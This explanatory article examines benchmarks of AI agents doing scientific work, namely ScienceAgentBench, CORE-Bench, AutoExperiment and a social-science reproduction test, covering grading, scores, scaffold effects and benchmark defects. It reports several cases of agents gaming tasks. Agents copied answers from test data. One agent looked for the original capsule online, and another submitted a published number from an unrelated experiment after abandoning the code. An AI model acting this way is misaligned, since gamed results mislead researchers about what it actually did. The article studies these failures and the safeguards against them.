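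If the output is a figure, GPT-4o scores it against the reference figure three times, and an average of 60 or more is a pass. For example, GPT-4o grades the agent's map in a task about gaps in Toronto's fire station coverage. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o's scores agreed reasonably well with people's. But a judge that compares pictures may be too generous to a good-looking map with a few stations in the wrong place. Human graders also had trouble with figures, and disagreed about colors, scales and labels.

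### Safeguards and first results

Chen and colleagues noticed early on that some agents cheated. On tasks that required training a model, OpenHands, a general-purpose programming scaffold, sometimes read the correct answers from the test data and submitted them. The researchers therefore replaced the test answers with dummy values such as −1 and kept the real ones for grading.

To catch memorized code, ScienceAgentBench deleted five random entries from each test set where it could. Many published programs download a standard dataset automatically, so an agent that reproduces one from memory will use the full dataset, and its output won't match the expected result. Some test sets had to stay intact because, for example, deleting entries would leave holes in a map. The deletion also won't catch an agent that remembers the right method and applies it to the files provided.

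The first experiments compared OpenHands with self-debug, a much simpler scaffold in which the model runs its program, reads any error messages and tries again. A third option, direct prompting, gave the model one try at writing the program without running it. Each figure below comes from the best of three attempts at each task, without expert advice:

| Model and setup | Ran without errors | Met the criterion | Code similarity | Cost per task |
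|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct prompting | 35.3% | 3.9% | 79.4 | $0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 87.3% | 21.6% | 83.6 | $0.958 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | 92.2% | 32.4% | 86.4 | $0.057 |
| o1-preview, self-debug | 92.2% | 42.2% | 88.4 | $0.636 |

With self-debug, Claude's programs nearly always ran, but only about a third of them met the success criterion. Error messages helped Claude fix crashes, but it got no error message when a program ran and gave a wrong answer. Code similarity is nearly useless for ranking these agents. o1-preview succeeded about eleven times as often as Llama but scored only nine points higher on code similarity.

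Expert advice raised Claude's success rate slightly, to 34.3%, but fewer of its programs ran. Chen and colleagues found that the advice often led models to replace familiar packages with specialized, less familiar ones.

### Later scores and confirmed errors

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *ScienceAgentBench* page, the best score is 33.3%, from OpenAI's o3 with the scaffold SAB Self-Debug. With a different scaffold, o3 scored only 9.8% and cost nearly three times as much. GPT-5 scored 30.4%. These are single runs, so they don't show that o3 is worse than o1-preview, which had three attempts at each task. The newest models on the page date from August 2025. Given the rise in SciCode scores, models from 2026 may fail fewer than two tasks in three.

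Some of the failures came from defects in the benchmark. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models compare each task's instructions, reference program, grading program and computing environment. They reported 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and its creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions name a file of heart recordings, but the reference program reads a different file. Another task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure in letters and symbols. The grading program searches that list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

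Both mistakes had survived several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who have written a solution take their own choices for granted and forget to put them in the instructions. Five language models checked all 102 tasks for about $23, so such an audit is affordable. The models may have missed other defects, so the 12 confirmed ones are a minimum. Correcting ScienceAgentBench raised some agents' scores and lowered others', whereas every model's score rose on the repaired SciCode.

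### For and against testing isolated steps

Chen and colleagues designed ScienceAgentBench partly in response to The AI Scientist, a 2024 system whose developers said it could automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. They argue that a system can't automate a study unless it can do each essential step, so researchers should test the steps before believing such claims. They consider this more reliable than having a language model review the finished paper. These tests can show that an agent isn't able to automate a particular study. For example, an agent that can't load a dataset of cell images won't complete a study based on them. But the tests can't show that an agent is able to automate a study, because one that can do every step on request may still be unable to plan the study and put the steps together.

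Isolated steps are also easier to grade. A Chern number is right or wrong once the instructions specify the band and the rounding, and graders don't have to decide how much credit a half-finished study deserves. The steps are also inexpensive to test. The o3 run on ScienceAgentBench cost about 11 cents per task, so researchers can afford to repeat it and measure how much the score varies.

A failure on a short task is also much easier to diagnose than a failed attempt at a whole study, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. Chen and colleagues had people grade all 102 of Claude's programs stage by stage, without telling them which ones had succeeded. A quarter of the failed programs scored below 50 out of 100 for loading the data, so their problems started before the analysis.

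But whoever isolates the step has already done some of the science. In the Haldane problem, a physicist decided to calculate the Chern number, divided the work into three functions and chose the range of the map. That range, from −6 to 6, is a strong hint, because the interesting region ends at about 5.2. A researcher starting from scratch might map the wrong range and see only part of the pattern.

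Testing steps in isolation also removes most of the work of dealing with earlier mistakes. ScienceAgentBench tasks start from data that annotators have already prepared. SciCode's standard setup carries errors forward, but the model writes only the next function and can't revise earlier ones. A physicist who saw that the finished map had the wrong signs would go back to the Hamiltonian to find the mistake.

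Neither benchmark requires the AI to interpret its results. Haldane argued that a material could show this kind of conduction without the strong magnetic field that physicists had thought necessary. A model can produce the correct map without connecting it to that claim. Similarly, an agent whose toxicity model scores 0.77 doesn't have to say whether anyone should use that model to screen drugs.

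Isolating a step makes the answers simpler but can make grading less fair. In a complete study, many small choices don't affect the conclusion as long as the researcher makes them consistently. When a test compares one function's output with a reference, the same choices can decide whether the function passes. Hu and colleagues found 77 cases of such unstated choices in SciCode, the largest group of scientific defects they found there. Other unstated choices do change the result. Tu and colleagues found a task in BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, whose reference program discards two samples, which the instructions don't mention. All five of their language models noticed this, but the experts who had reviewed the task had not.

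There is some evidence that agents have advanced further at single steps than at whole projects. In a spring 2026 update to its AstaBench suite of science tests, Ai2 (2026), a research institute, reported that GPT-5.5 had set new highs in several component skills, especially running code and analyzing data. The hardest category, which requires completing a research project from start to finish, still distinguished agents that could do the whole project from models that could do only individual steps.

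## Re-running the authors' code: CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can take the code and data behind a published paper, get the code running on a new computer, and find particular results in the output. Scientists have already chosen the method and written the program, so the agent needs much less scientific knowledge than it does for SciCode. Most of its work is software maintenance, such as installing old packages, finding the right script, and fixing whatever has stopped working since the authors last ran the code.

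People also often fail to reproduce papers when they have the original code and data. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 such attempts on machine-learning papers from a 2022 challenge and found that only 18 fully succeeded. In six cases, participants could not fully reproduce the paper even after talking to its authors.

### Ninety papers and three levels of help

Checking whether a single paper reproduces can take hours, so Siegel and colleagues looked for carefully packaged work on CodeOcean, where researchers publish "capsules" of code, data and the software needed to run them. From 5,090 capsules, they selected 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. The code had to be in Python or R, finish within 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command and give nearly the same results every time. Agent developers can practice on 45 of the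 papers, and the other 45 are for testing.

Each paper becomes three tasks, which differ in how much help the agent gets:

| Level | What the agent receives | What the designers withhold | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All the output of a successful run | Nothing it needs | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | Code, data, instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the original software environment | The output | Run one command, then find the answers |
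| Hard | Code, data and the authors' README, a text file that describes the project | The output, the Dockerfile and the script that starts the run | Install the software, work out what to run, run it, then find the answers |

The questions are the same at all three levels, so the benchmark has 270 tasks but only 181 questions, with one to eight per paper. For one question, the agent must report a neural network's test accuracy after its tenth round of training. For another, it must find a chart of kitchen air quality in autumn and read off the correlation between two variables. Siegel and colleagues tried to give each task at least one question that an agent couldn't answer by guessing. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and its CORE-Bench score is the share of tasks it passes.

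The correct answer is whatever the code produced when Siegel and colleagues ran it, even if the paper gives a different number. If the hydrologists' code in the invented stream study gives a slope of 0.40 but their paper reports 0.42, an agent passes by submitting 0.40 and doesn't need to notice the conflict.

### The first scores

The best agent in 2024 was GPT-4o in the CORE-Agent scaffold, which solved 60% of the Easy tasks, 58% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. Siegel and colleagues had adapted CORE-Agent in a few days from AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, by adding hints and an automatic check of the answer file's format. Without those changes, GPT-4o solved only 7% of the Hard tasks.

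Scores dropped so far between Medium and Hard because the agent now had to install the software and work out which command to run. In one Hard task, the agent installed version 0.14.4 of a package for simulating how things spread through networks, but the paper's script needed a component that worked only in version 0.6. The agent realized it needed an older version but reached its $4 spending limit before finding out which one. During the same task, it searched for the capsule on CodeOcean and looked up how to create an account there, but its browser couldn't display the site. Siegel and colleagues blocked CodeOcean in the version they released.

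Raising the budget limit to $10 made little difference on the practice papers, increasing GPT-4o's score on Hard tasks from 26% to 31%. Its successful runs were usually quick and cost $0.54 on average, compared with $2.59 for failures. GPT-4o was also unreliable, and over three runs of the Hard test papers it solved 31% at least once but only 9% every time.

### A tolerance built from three runs

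Some programs use random numbers, so a correct re-run can give a slightly different answer. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, give the formula in the form of a short program. In ordinary notation it is

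mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation (calculated with n − 1), and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, t is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends 4.97 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

Suppose the three runs give a model's accuracy as 81%, 82% and 83%. The mean is 82% and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, so the grading program accepts anything from 77.0% to 87.0%. The interval is this wide because three runs are too few to estimate precisely how much the results vary. If another model in the same paper has an accuracy of 85%, an agent that reports that figure by mistake will pass.

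If all three runs give exactly 0.6, the standard deviation is zero and the interval contains only 0.6. But computers store most decimals approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An agent's computer may do the same sums in a different order from the designers' computer, and an answer that differs in the sixteenth decimal place then counts as wrong. The rule was therefore strictest for answers that don't vary between runs, which should have been the easiest to grade and make up 164 of the 181 questions.

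### How a 42% score became 95%

Kapoor and colleagues later tested models on the Hard level of the test papers for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using a version of CORE-Agent rebuilt to work with many models. GPT-5 scored 27%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result before late November 2025, at 51%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and told the leaderboard's team that it did far better. On December 3, 2025, after three days of checking, Sayash Kapoor announced the result under the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model had solved 35 of the 45 tasks, or 78%. The run also cost less, $87 compared with $169, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

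Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. Some were the tiny decimal differences described above, and others came from vague questions that the agent had answered reasonably but not as the designers expected. The team checked the agent's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It also removed a task whose code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. That left Opus 4.5 with 42 of 44 tasks, or 95%. (The total rose from 35 to 42, seven rather than eight, so the old grading had presumably already passed one of these nine tasks.) In the two remaining failures, the agent couldn't resolve package conflicts or didn't identify the right results.

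The grading corrections were worth 17 percentage points and the change of scaffold 36, all with the same model.

### Why the scaffold mattered so much

Claude Code didn't help every model. These scores are from before the regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

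The gap for Opus 4.1 is four tasks in a single run of each scaffold, so it could be chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much too large to be chance.

Kapoor was unsure of the cause and offered two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weak models, may have hindered strong ones.

Later results are evidence against the second guess. Nadgir and colleagues tested several models and scaffolds on a corrected set of 39 tasks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all of them. The same model solved 36 in Claude Code. However, agents had five hours per task in CORE-Agent and 45 minutes in the other scaffolds. Across both Opus models, Claude Code had seven failures, and five were timeouts, including one where Opus 4.6 had already calculated the right answer. The longer limit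 may explain why CORE-Agent scored higher, but a perfect score is still good evidence that CORE-Agent's instructions don't hold back every strong model.

Opus 4.5 now scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, so most of the gap between the two had disappeared. Better grading can't easily explain this, because it had added 17 points to Claude Code's score in December, whereas CORE-Agent's score rose by 40. The tasks had also partly changed, and something else about the runs probably had too.

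The gap had not narrowed for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex at the same reasoning setting. Results can also depend on the version of the scaffold. GPT-5.1 did about 40% better in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

The logs of these runs show how a scaffold changes the outcome. In one task, the agent must re-run a program that classifies data and report a measure of its accuracy. When GPT-5.4 ran the program in Codex, the program crashed because the folder's name was too long for a channel that the program's parts used to communicate. The model found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. In CORE-Agent, the same model found that the data folder was empty because its links pointed to the wrong place. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for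 the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

Agents in CORE-Agent also relied much more on reading charts. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Across the scaffolds, these readings were right 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code and was seeking the answer another way.

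Agents that found the cause of a problem in the authors' program and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the analysis from scratch. The difference was just as large on the 26 tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches, so it probably isn't explained by agents rewriting more often on harder tasks. The difference suggests that an agent's score on CORE-Bench is a poor guide to how it will do on tests that withhold the code.

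### Faults that weak agents never reached

When the best agents could solve only a fifth of the Hard tasks, they often failed on the rest because they couldn't install the right package versions. Agents that failed this early couldn't reveal faults in the benchmark, such as a grading rule that rejected correct answers or a file in the capsule that already contained the answer. These faults went unnoticed for over a year, even though Siegel and colleagues had checked every capsule by hand.

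Once agents were strong enough, Nadgir and colleagues searched systematically for faults in the tasks. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious passes and failures, then read the flagged logs themselves, along with the logs of every task an agent had failed. They found at least one fault in 31 of the 45 Hard test tasks.

Fifteen tasks contained errors, most of which could make a good agent fail. One question asked for the highest value on a chart's vertical axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. The designers assumed another answer would not vary because it was the same in all three of their runs. After several agents failed that task without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer did vary.

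Twenty tasks, including four of those with errors, had shortcuts that let an agent pass without reproducing anything. In one, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a chart. It could guess the label from the code, because the plotting software always assigns colors in the same order. In another, it only had to count the rows marked "TRUE" in a table that came with the data.

The researchers removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten, leaving 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1. They also widened the prediction interval at both ends by about one part in 100,000, so that differences in the sixteenth decimal place no longer affect grading. A separate rule covers rounding. In a task about drug data, the code calculates 0.4929241 but the chart's legend shows 0.493, and the grading program now accepts both.

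Shortcuts were evidently not the main reason for the high scores. On the corrected tasks, the best agent solved all 39 and the next four each missed one. CORE-Bench can therefore no longer rank the strongest agents by accuracy, but it can still compare their costs. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and cost about 60% less.

### The second test set

When Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench, they also set aside tasks from other papers and kept the selection private. They planned to use these tasks once an agent passed 80%, and Kapoor promised in December 2025 to open them. New tasks are useful because developers adjust their scaffolds after studying failures on the public ones, so part of a high score may come from fitting those particular papers.

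CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), which Nadgir and colleagues released in June 2026, probably grew out of the promised set, though they don't say so. They started with 30 tasks written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, removed faulty ones and added a few, and ended with 19. Ten are from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Most of these fields are new to the benchmark, so an agent tuned to the quirks of medical or social-science code should do worse on them.

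The agents did about as well as before. Twelve versions of Codex, with different models and settings, solved between 84% and 100% of the tasks, and two of them solved every task. Because there were only 19 tasks, the highest and lowest scores differ by just three tasks, and an agent with a perfect score could have a true success rate as low as 83%. The result rules out a large drop in performance in unfamiliar fields, but not a modest one.

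### From selected papers to ordinary ones

Kapoor concedes that real reproduction may be harder than CORE-Bench in two ways. The benchmark leaves out code that takes more than 45 minutes to run, and the agent has to reproduce only a few selected results instead of the whole paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) adds the more basic objection that papers are on CodeOcean because someone already got them to run. Siegel and colleagues accepted this limit on purpose, since a test of re-running needs code that works. The 95% success rate therefore applies to papers that reproduce, and gives little indication of how many papers do.

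A small experiment by Nadgir and colleagues gives some idea of the difference. They chose 20 papers, half award-winning machine-learning papers and half from social science, without requiring proof that the code worked. Five researchers, all co-authors of the study, each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using an agent for five and no AI for the other five.

| Result of the attempt | With an agent | Without AI |
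|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the paper | 15 | 11 |
| Within the prediction interval | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |

The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex at its highest reasoning setting, which had solved 97% of CORE-Bench v1.1. Here the agent and a researcher working with it matched the paper in 18 of 25 attempts, or 72%. Some of the failures may be due to problems in the papers, because the target this time was the published number. Nobody knew beforehand whether the machine-learning papers would reproduce, and Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two social-science papers that earlier checkers had not reproduced perfectly. The papers also posed problems that CORE-Bench excludes. One would have required more than ten days of training, so the agent and the researcher decided to use models that the authors had already trained.

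The agent worked alone in 19 of the 25 sessions. Researchers without an agent took about 2.1 times as long, and the real difference is probably larger because five of their attempts hit the three-hour limit. The researchers knew when they had an agent and had a stake in the result, so the time saved may not be typical.

Someone who runs an agent on an unfamiliar paper also needs to know when to distrust its answer, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. In repeated runs of the benchmark, Codex agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32% in their answers. Their confidence fell as they ran into more error messages, but the number of error messages was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

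In large collections of papers, missing files may now be a bigger obstacle than weak agents. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow for 92 studies that use instrumental variables, a statistical technique for estimating cause and effect. The workflow reproduced 87% of the studies from start to finish, and the failures came from incomplete materials, not unstable calculations.

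### Checking 4,452 economics articles

The largest attempt to re-run published research with a language model dates from September 2026. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) collected every available replication package since 2000 from five leading economics journals. These packages contain the code and data that such journals require authors to publish with an article. A model redid the original calculations and compared the results with the published ones. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 articles or their appendices (78%).

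The 78% figure counts every article with at least one mismatch, and an article can contain hundreds of numbers, so the figure can be high even if few of the numbers are wrong. Articles vary in how many numbers they report, but suppose each has 500, including its appendix, and each number independently has a 0.3% chance of differing from what the code produces. Then 78% of the articles would have at least one mismatch (1 − 0.997^500), even though 99.7% of the numbers are right.

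It is also compatible with what human teams have found. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports checks of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible from the authors' files, but about a quarter of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

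A flag may also be the model's mistake. CORE-Bench's designers know what each program should produce because they ran it, but a workflow that covers thousands of articles has no such answer key. When the model's number differs from the published one, the authors may have made an error or left out a file. Newer software may also give a different result, or the model may have run the wrong version of the analysis. Schwartz and colleagues recognize this, and treat reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow has understood the original code. They improve it as they learn from individual cases and apply the changes to the whole collection, so the counts may still move, especially for appendices, where much of the computing was unfinished in September. The total of 3,460 doesn't separate the possible causes, or distinguish a slip in the last decimal place from a reversed conclusion.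 It is more useful as a list of articles to examine than as a measure of how much economics is wrong. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which has not endorsed the results.)

A model that can run an article's code can improve and extend the analysis as well as compare numbers. For 496 articles, the workflow sped up a calculation more than tenfold with similar or better accuracy, sometimes through ordinary programming improvements and sometimes by replacing an approximation with an exact formula. For 923, it developed an additional analysis that fits the article's goals and assumptions.

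The workflow also tested how much the results depend on small parts of the data. In 963 of the 1,908 articles where Schwartz and colleagues applied this test, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. In many of these articles the estimate may be minor, and an estimate close to zero can double without changing any conclusion. But a fragile estimate can still be reproduced exactly, and an agent that did so would get full marks on CORE-Bench.

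## Writing the missing code: AutoExperiment and a social-science test

CORE-Bench gives the agent all of the paper's code. AutoExperiment removes some of it, and Kohler and colleagues removed all of it in their test on social-science papers. Both designs make reproduction harder, and together they help show whether agents fail because the code is difficult to write or because the paper leaves out information they need.

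### Removing functions from a working program

Kim, Wilf and colleagues presented the AutoExperiment benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication* at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The agent gets a machine-learning paper, its code with n key functions missing, and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and obtain the paper's results.

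If n were zero, this would be re-running. As n rises, the task moves towards re-implementation, which Kim and colleagues call "replication".

Suppose the program in the invented stream study has five functions. They read the files, discard readings from sensors out of the water, average the rest by day, match them with air temperatures and fit the line. If only the discarding function is missing, the agent can tell from the other four what data goes in and what has to come out. A leftover setting called "max_daily_swing" might even reveal the cleaning rule that the hydrologists forgot to describe in their paper. If all five functions are missing, the agent loses most of these clues. It still has the command, so it knows where the program starts. Agents on CORE-Bench's Hard tasks had to work that out themselves.

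Kim and colleagues found that agents' performance fell rapidly as n, the number of missing functions, increased. Some of that fall is expected because every missing function has to be right, as in SciCode. If scores fell faster than independent mistakes could explain, agents had probably been using some of these functions, when they were present, to work out the others.

### Pass@1 and pass@5

AutoExperiment's scores also depend on how many attempts the agent gets. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@5 is the probability that at least one attempt in five does. Testers estimate both for each task and average them over all tasks. Here is a small invented example with four tasks and five attempts at each:

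| Task | Successful attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2 of 5 | 40% | 100% |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | 100% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 40% | 75% |

If testers make more than five attempts, they can get a steadier estimate by asking what share of all possible groups of five contains a success. For m attempts with c successes, the general formula is

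pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. With ten attempts and two successes, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while pass@1 is only 20%.

Kim and colleagues report a large gap between the two measures, so their agents could often write the right code but not reliably. They suggest using a verifier, a program or model that picks the best of several attempts. In the invented example, picking an attempt at random would give the right result 40% of the time, and a perfect verifier would raise this to 75%.

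A good verifier for reproduction is hard to build because a wrong attempt may run without errors and give a plausible number. Comparing attempts with the published result would identify the right one, but an agent that chose its method this way would be fitting the method to the answer.

Agents that could interact with the environment, for example to debug their code, also beat "agentless" setups, in which software leads the model through fixed steps. As on ScienceAgentBench, debugging mostly helps with crashes, and much less when a function runs but discards the wrong readings. Feedback on the code can catch that kind of mistake too. In *RECODE-H*, Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5 improve strongly when they get feedback on their research code.

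### Forty-eight papers without their code

Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex can reproduce a large share of social-science findings when given the original studies' code. Kohler and colleagues tested whether agents can do so with only the data and a description of the methods.

They started with 109 papers from the Institute for Replication, which organizes researchers to check published social science. Human checkers had reproduced 59 perfectly. Five of those lacked usable data and six had no tables the software could extract. That left 48 papers, 29 in economics and 19 in political science. The papers cover subjects such as sports-club vouchers for schoolchildren and warfare in pre-colonial India. The original programs average more than 5,000 lines, mostly in the statistical languages Stata and R, and the agents had to write theirs in Python.

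Because people had already reproduced the chosen papers, problems with the original code can't explain why an agent gets a different number, although the paper may describe that code badly.

### Keeping the results from the agent

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, the agent works from a description of the paper and never sees the paper itself. A language model reads the paper and writes a structured description of the research question, the data, the cleaning steps and the regression formulas, leaving out all results and conclusions. Another model copies the results tables and blanks every number, along with the stars that mark statistical significance. The agent receives the description, the empty tables and the least processed version of the data, and writes one program to fill in each table.

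There is good reason to go this far, because Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving agents the paper as well as the code slightly improved their performance but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible.

The paper and the original code stayed on the same computer, outside the agent's permitted folder. Kohler and colleagues therefore searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, had a model review each run, inspected the suspicious ones by hand, and repeated any run with a leak. They also used a model to look for programs in which results were typed in rather than calculated. It flagged 42 of 335 runs as at least somewhat suspect, but those runs had lower grades on average than the rest, so typed-in results probably didn't inflate the scores.

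The agents might still have remembered the results, since all 48 papers appeared years before the models' training cutoff. To test this, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before the cutoff with five from after it and found no significant difference. Ten papers are too few to rule out an effect, but remembering one published number would be little help to an agent that has to fill in whole tables by running a program.

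### Three ways to compare a coefficient

Most of the important numbers in these tables are regression coefficients. Like the slope in the stream study, a coefficient measures how much one quantity changes with another. It usually comes with a standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Kohler and colleagues checked whether the agent's coefficient had the same sign as the original, how far apart the two were in percent, and how far apart they were in standard errors:

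distance = |agent's coefficient − published coefficient| / published standard error

A distance of up to 1.96 puts the agent's number inside the original 95% confidence interval. For the percentage difference, they gave letter grades:

| Grade | Difference from the published number |
|---|---|
| A | Under 2% |
| B | 2% to 20% |
| C | 20% to 40% |
| D | 40% to 60% |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign |
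| F | No number submitted |

(Published values very close to zero have separate limits, because a tiny difference can be a huge percentage of them.)

The two measures of distance can disagree. Suppose the hydrologists' slope of 0.42 has a standard error of 0.03 and an agent gets 0.50. The difference is 19%, so the agent earns a B, but its estimate is 2.7 standard errors away and falls outside the confidence interval. If the standard error were 0.20 and the agent got 0.10, it would earn an E for a difference of 76%, but its estimate would be inside the interval.

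The confidence interval is a lenient test here because it allows for differences between samples. The agent has the same sample as the original study, so the right analysis should give almost exactly the same number. The share of coefficients within 2% better measures whether the agent repeated the original analysis.

### Results by model and scaffold

The April version of the study, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), gives these figures for the seven agents:

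| Model and scaffold | Same sign | Within 2% | Time per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 91% | 43% | 35 min | $7.54 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 85% | 38% | 12 min | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 85% | 34% | 19 min | $3.62 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 85% | 32% | 12 min | Not reported |
| GLM-5, mini-SWE-agent | 80% | 30% | 24 min | $0.93 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 79% | 23% | 24 min | $2.10 |
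| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 21% | 8 min | $1.11 |

OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are open-source scaffolds, and GLM-5 is a model anyone can download. In the revised version, the lowest rate of matching signs is 75% and the highest is still 91%. Guessing "positive" every time would score 68%, so even 91% is less impressive than it looks. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell inside the original confidence interval.

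GPT-5.4 has both the best and the worst results in the table. In OpenCode it matched twice as many coefficients to within 2% as in mini-SWE-agent, but took more than four times as long. The revised version contains only weak evidence that agents in general would do better if they worked longer. When Kohler and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on papers of the same difficulty, doubling the amount of text the model wrote was associated with a rise of only a tenth of a grade.

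These percentages cover only the coefficients that each agent produced. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of all coefficients, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code produced 88%. If missing coefficients count as wrong, the agents matched the sign of roughly 78% and 75% respectively, which reduces GPT-5.4's lead by about half.

Results for whole papers are lower. No agent averaged an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, and none averaged a B or better on more than 63%. Some of the largest errors were less serious than they appear. In an informal check, most came from mismatched units, for instance when a paper reported dollars and the dataset was in cents.

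The agents weren't very consistent either. Kohler and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex three times on 20 papers. Most tables got the same or a neighboring grade each time, but 25% to 32% of individual coefficients differed between two runs of the same agent by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single run is therefore weak evidence about any particular number in a paper.

### Who made the mistake?

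To find the causes of failure, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agent's code with the original code for tables that scored below a B. GPT-5.4 looked for the source of each difference. The paper might omit or contradict something in the original code, the extracted description might omit something in the paper, or the agent might ignore something in the description. Sometimes the data was missing.

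The largest group of differences arose because the papers' descriptions were incomplete or didn't match the code. This doesn't mean the findings were wrong. The second largest group came from mistakes by the agents, though the strongest agents made relatively few.

One paper's data identifies political parties only by number, and the paper doesn't explain which number stands for which party. Claude Code assumed that the Democrats were party 100 and got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed that they were party 200 and got a B. Another paper reports an F-statistic, a number used to check a statistical method, without specifying which version. Claude Code used the default in a Python package, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out which version the authors' Stata program would have calculated and wrote its own code to calculate it.

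Identifying the cause in such cases is difficult, so the totals are rough. People who checked 53 of the reported differences agreed that 49 were meaningful. Of those 49, they confirmed the stated cause for 33, were unsure about ten and rejected six. When two people judged the same 27 differences, they gave the same verdict on the stated cause only 48% of the time.

The choice of model judge matters too. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 assign causes to 334 differences that GPT-5.4 had already judged. Claude attributed 44.6% of them to the agent, compared with 32.6% for GPT-5.4. The gap was nearly as large for agents that used other models as for agents that used GPT models, which suggests that bias toward GPT-based agents explains little of it.

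| Agent | Share blamed on the agent by GPT-5.4 | Share blamed on the agent by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 50% | 68% |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 40% | 56% |

### Difficult code or missing details?

For the two strongest agents in this comparison, both judges attributed about four-fifths of the differences to something other than the agent's mistakes. Writing the code was evidently no longer these agents' main problem in these two fields, at least when they had a careful description to work from. For GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent, writing the code, or at least following the description, was still the main problem. Vague papers can't explain all of the four-fifths, because some of those differences came from missing data or errors in the extracted descriptions. A trivial difference also counts the same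 in these shares as one that reverses a result.

AutoExperiment can't separate the two difficulties as clearly. When Kim and colleagues remove a function, the agent has to write the missing code, but it may also lose the only record of a choice that the paper doesn't mention. Either difficulty could explain the rapid fall in scores.

Whether an error is attributed to the agent or to a vague paper depends partly on the agent's skill. If the dataset with the numbered parties also named the politicians, a careful researcher could look up a few famous ones and find out which number meant Democrat. The paper would be just as vague, but the gap would no longer cause an error. Kohler and colleagues similarly explain that better agents have fewer errors that trace back to the paper because they fill more of its gaps correctly.

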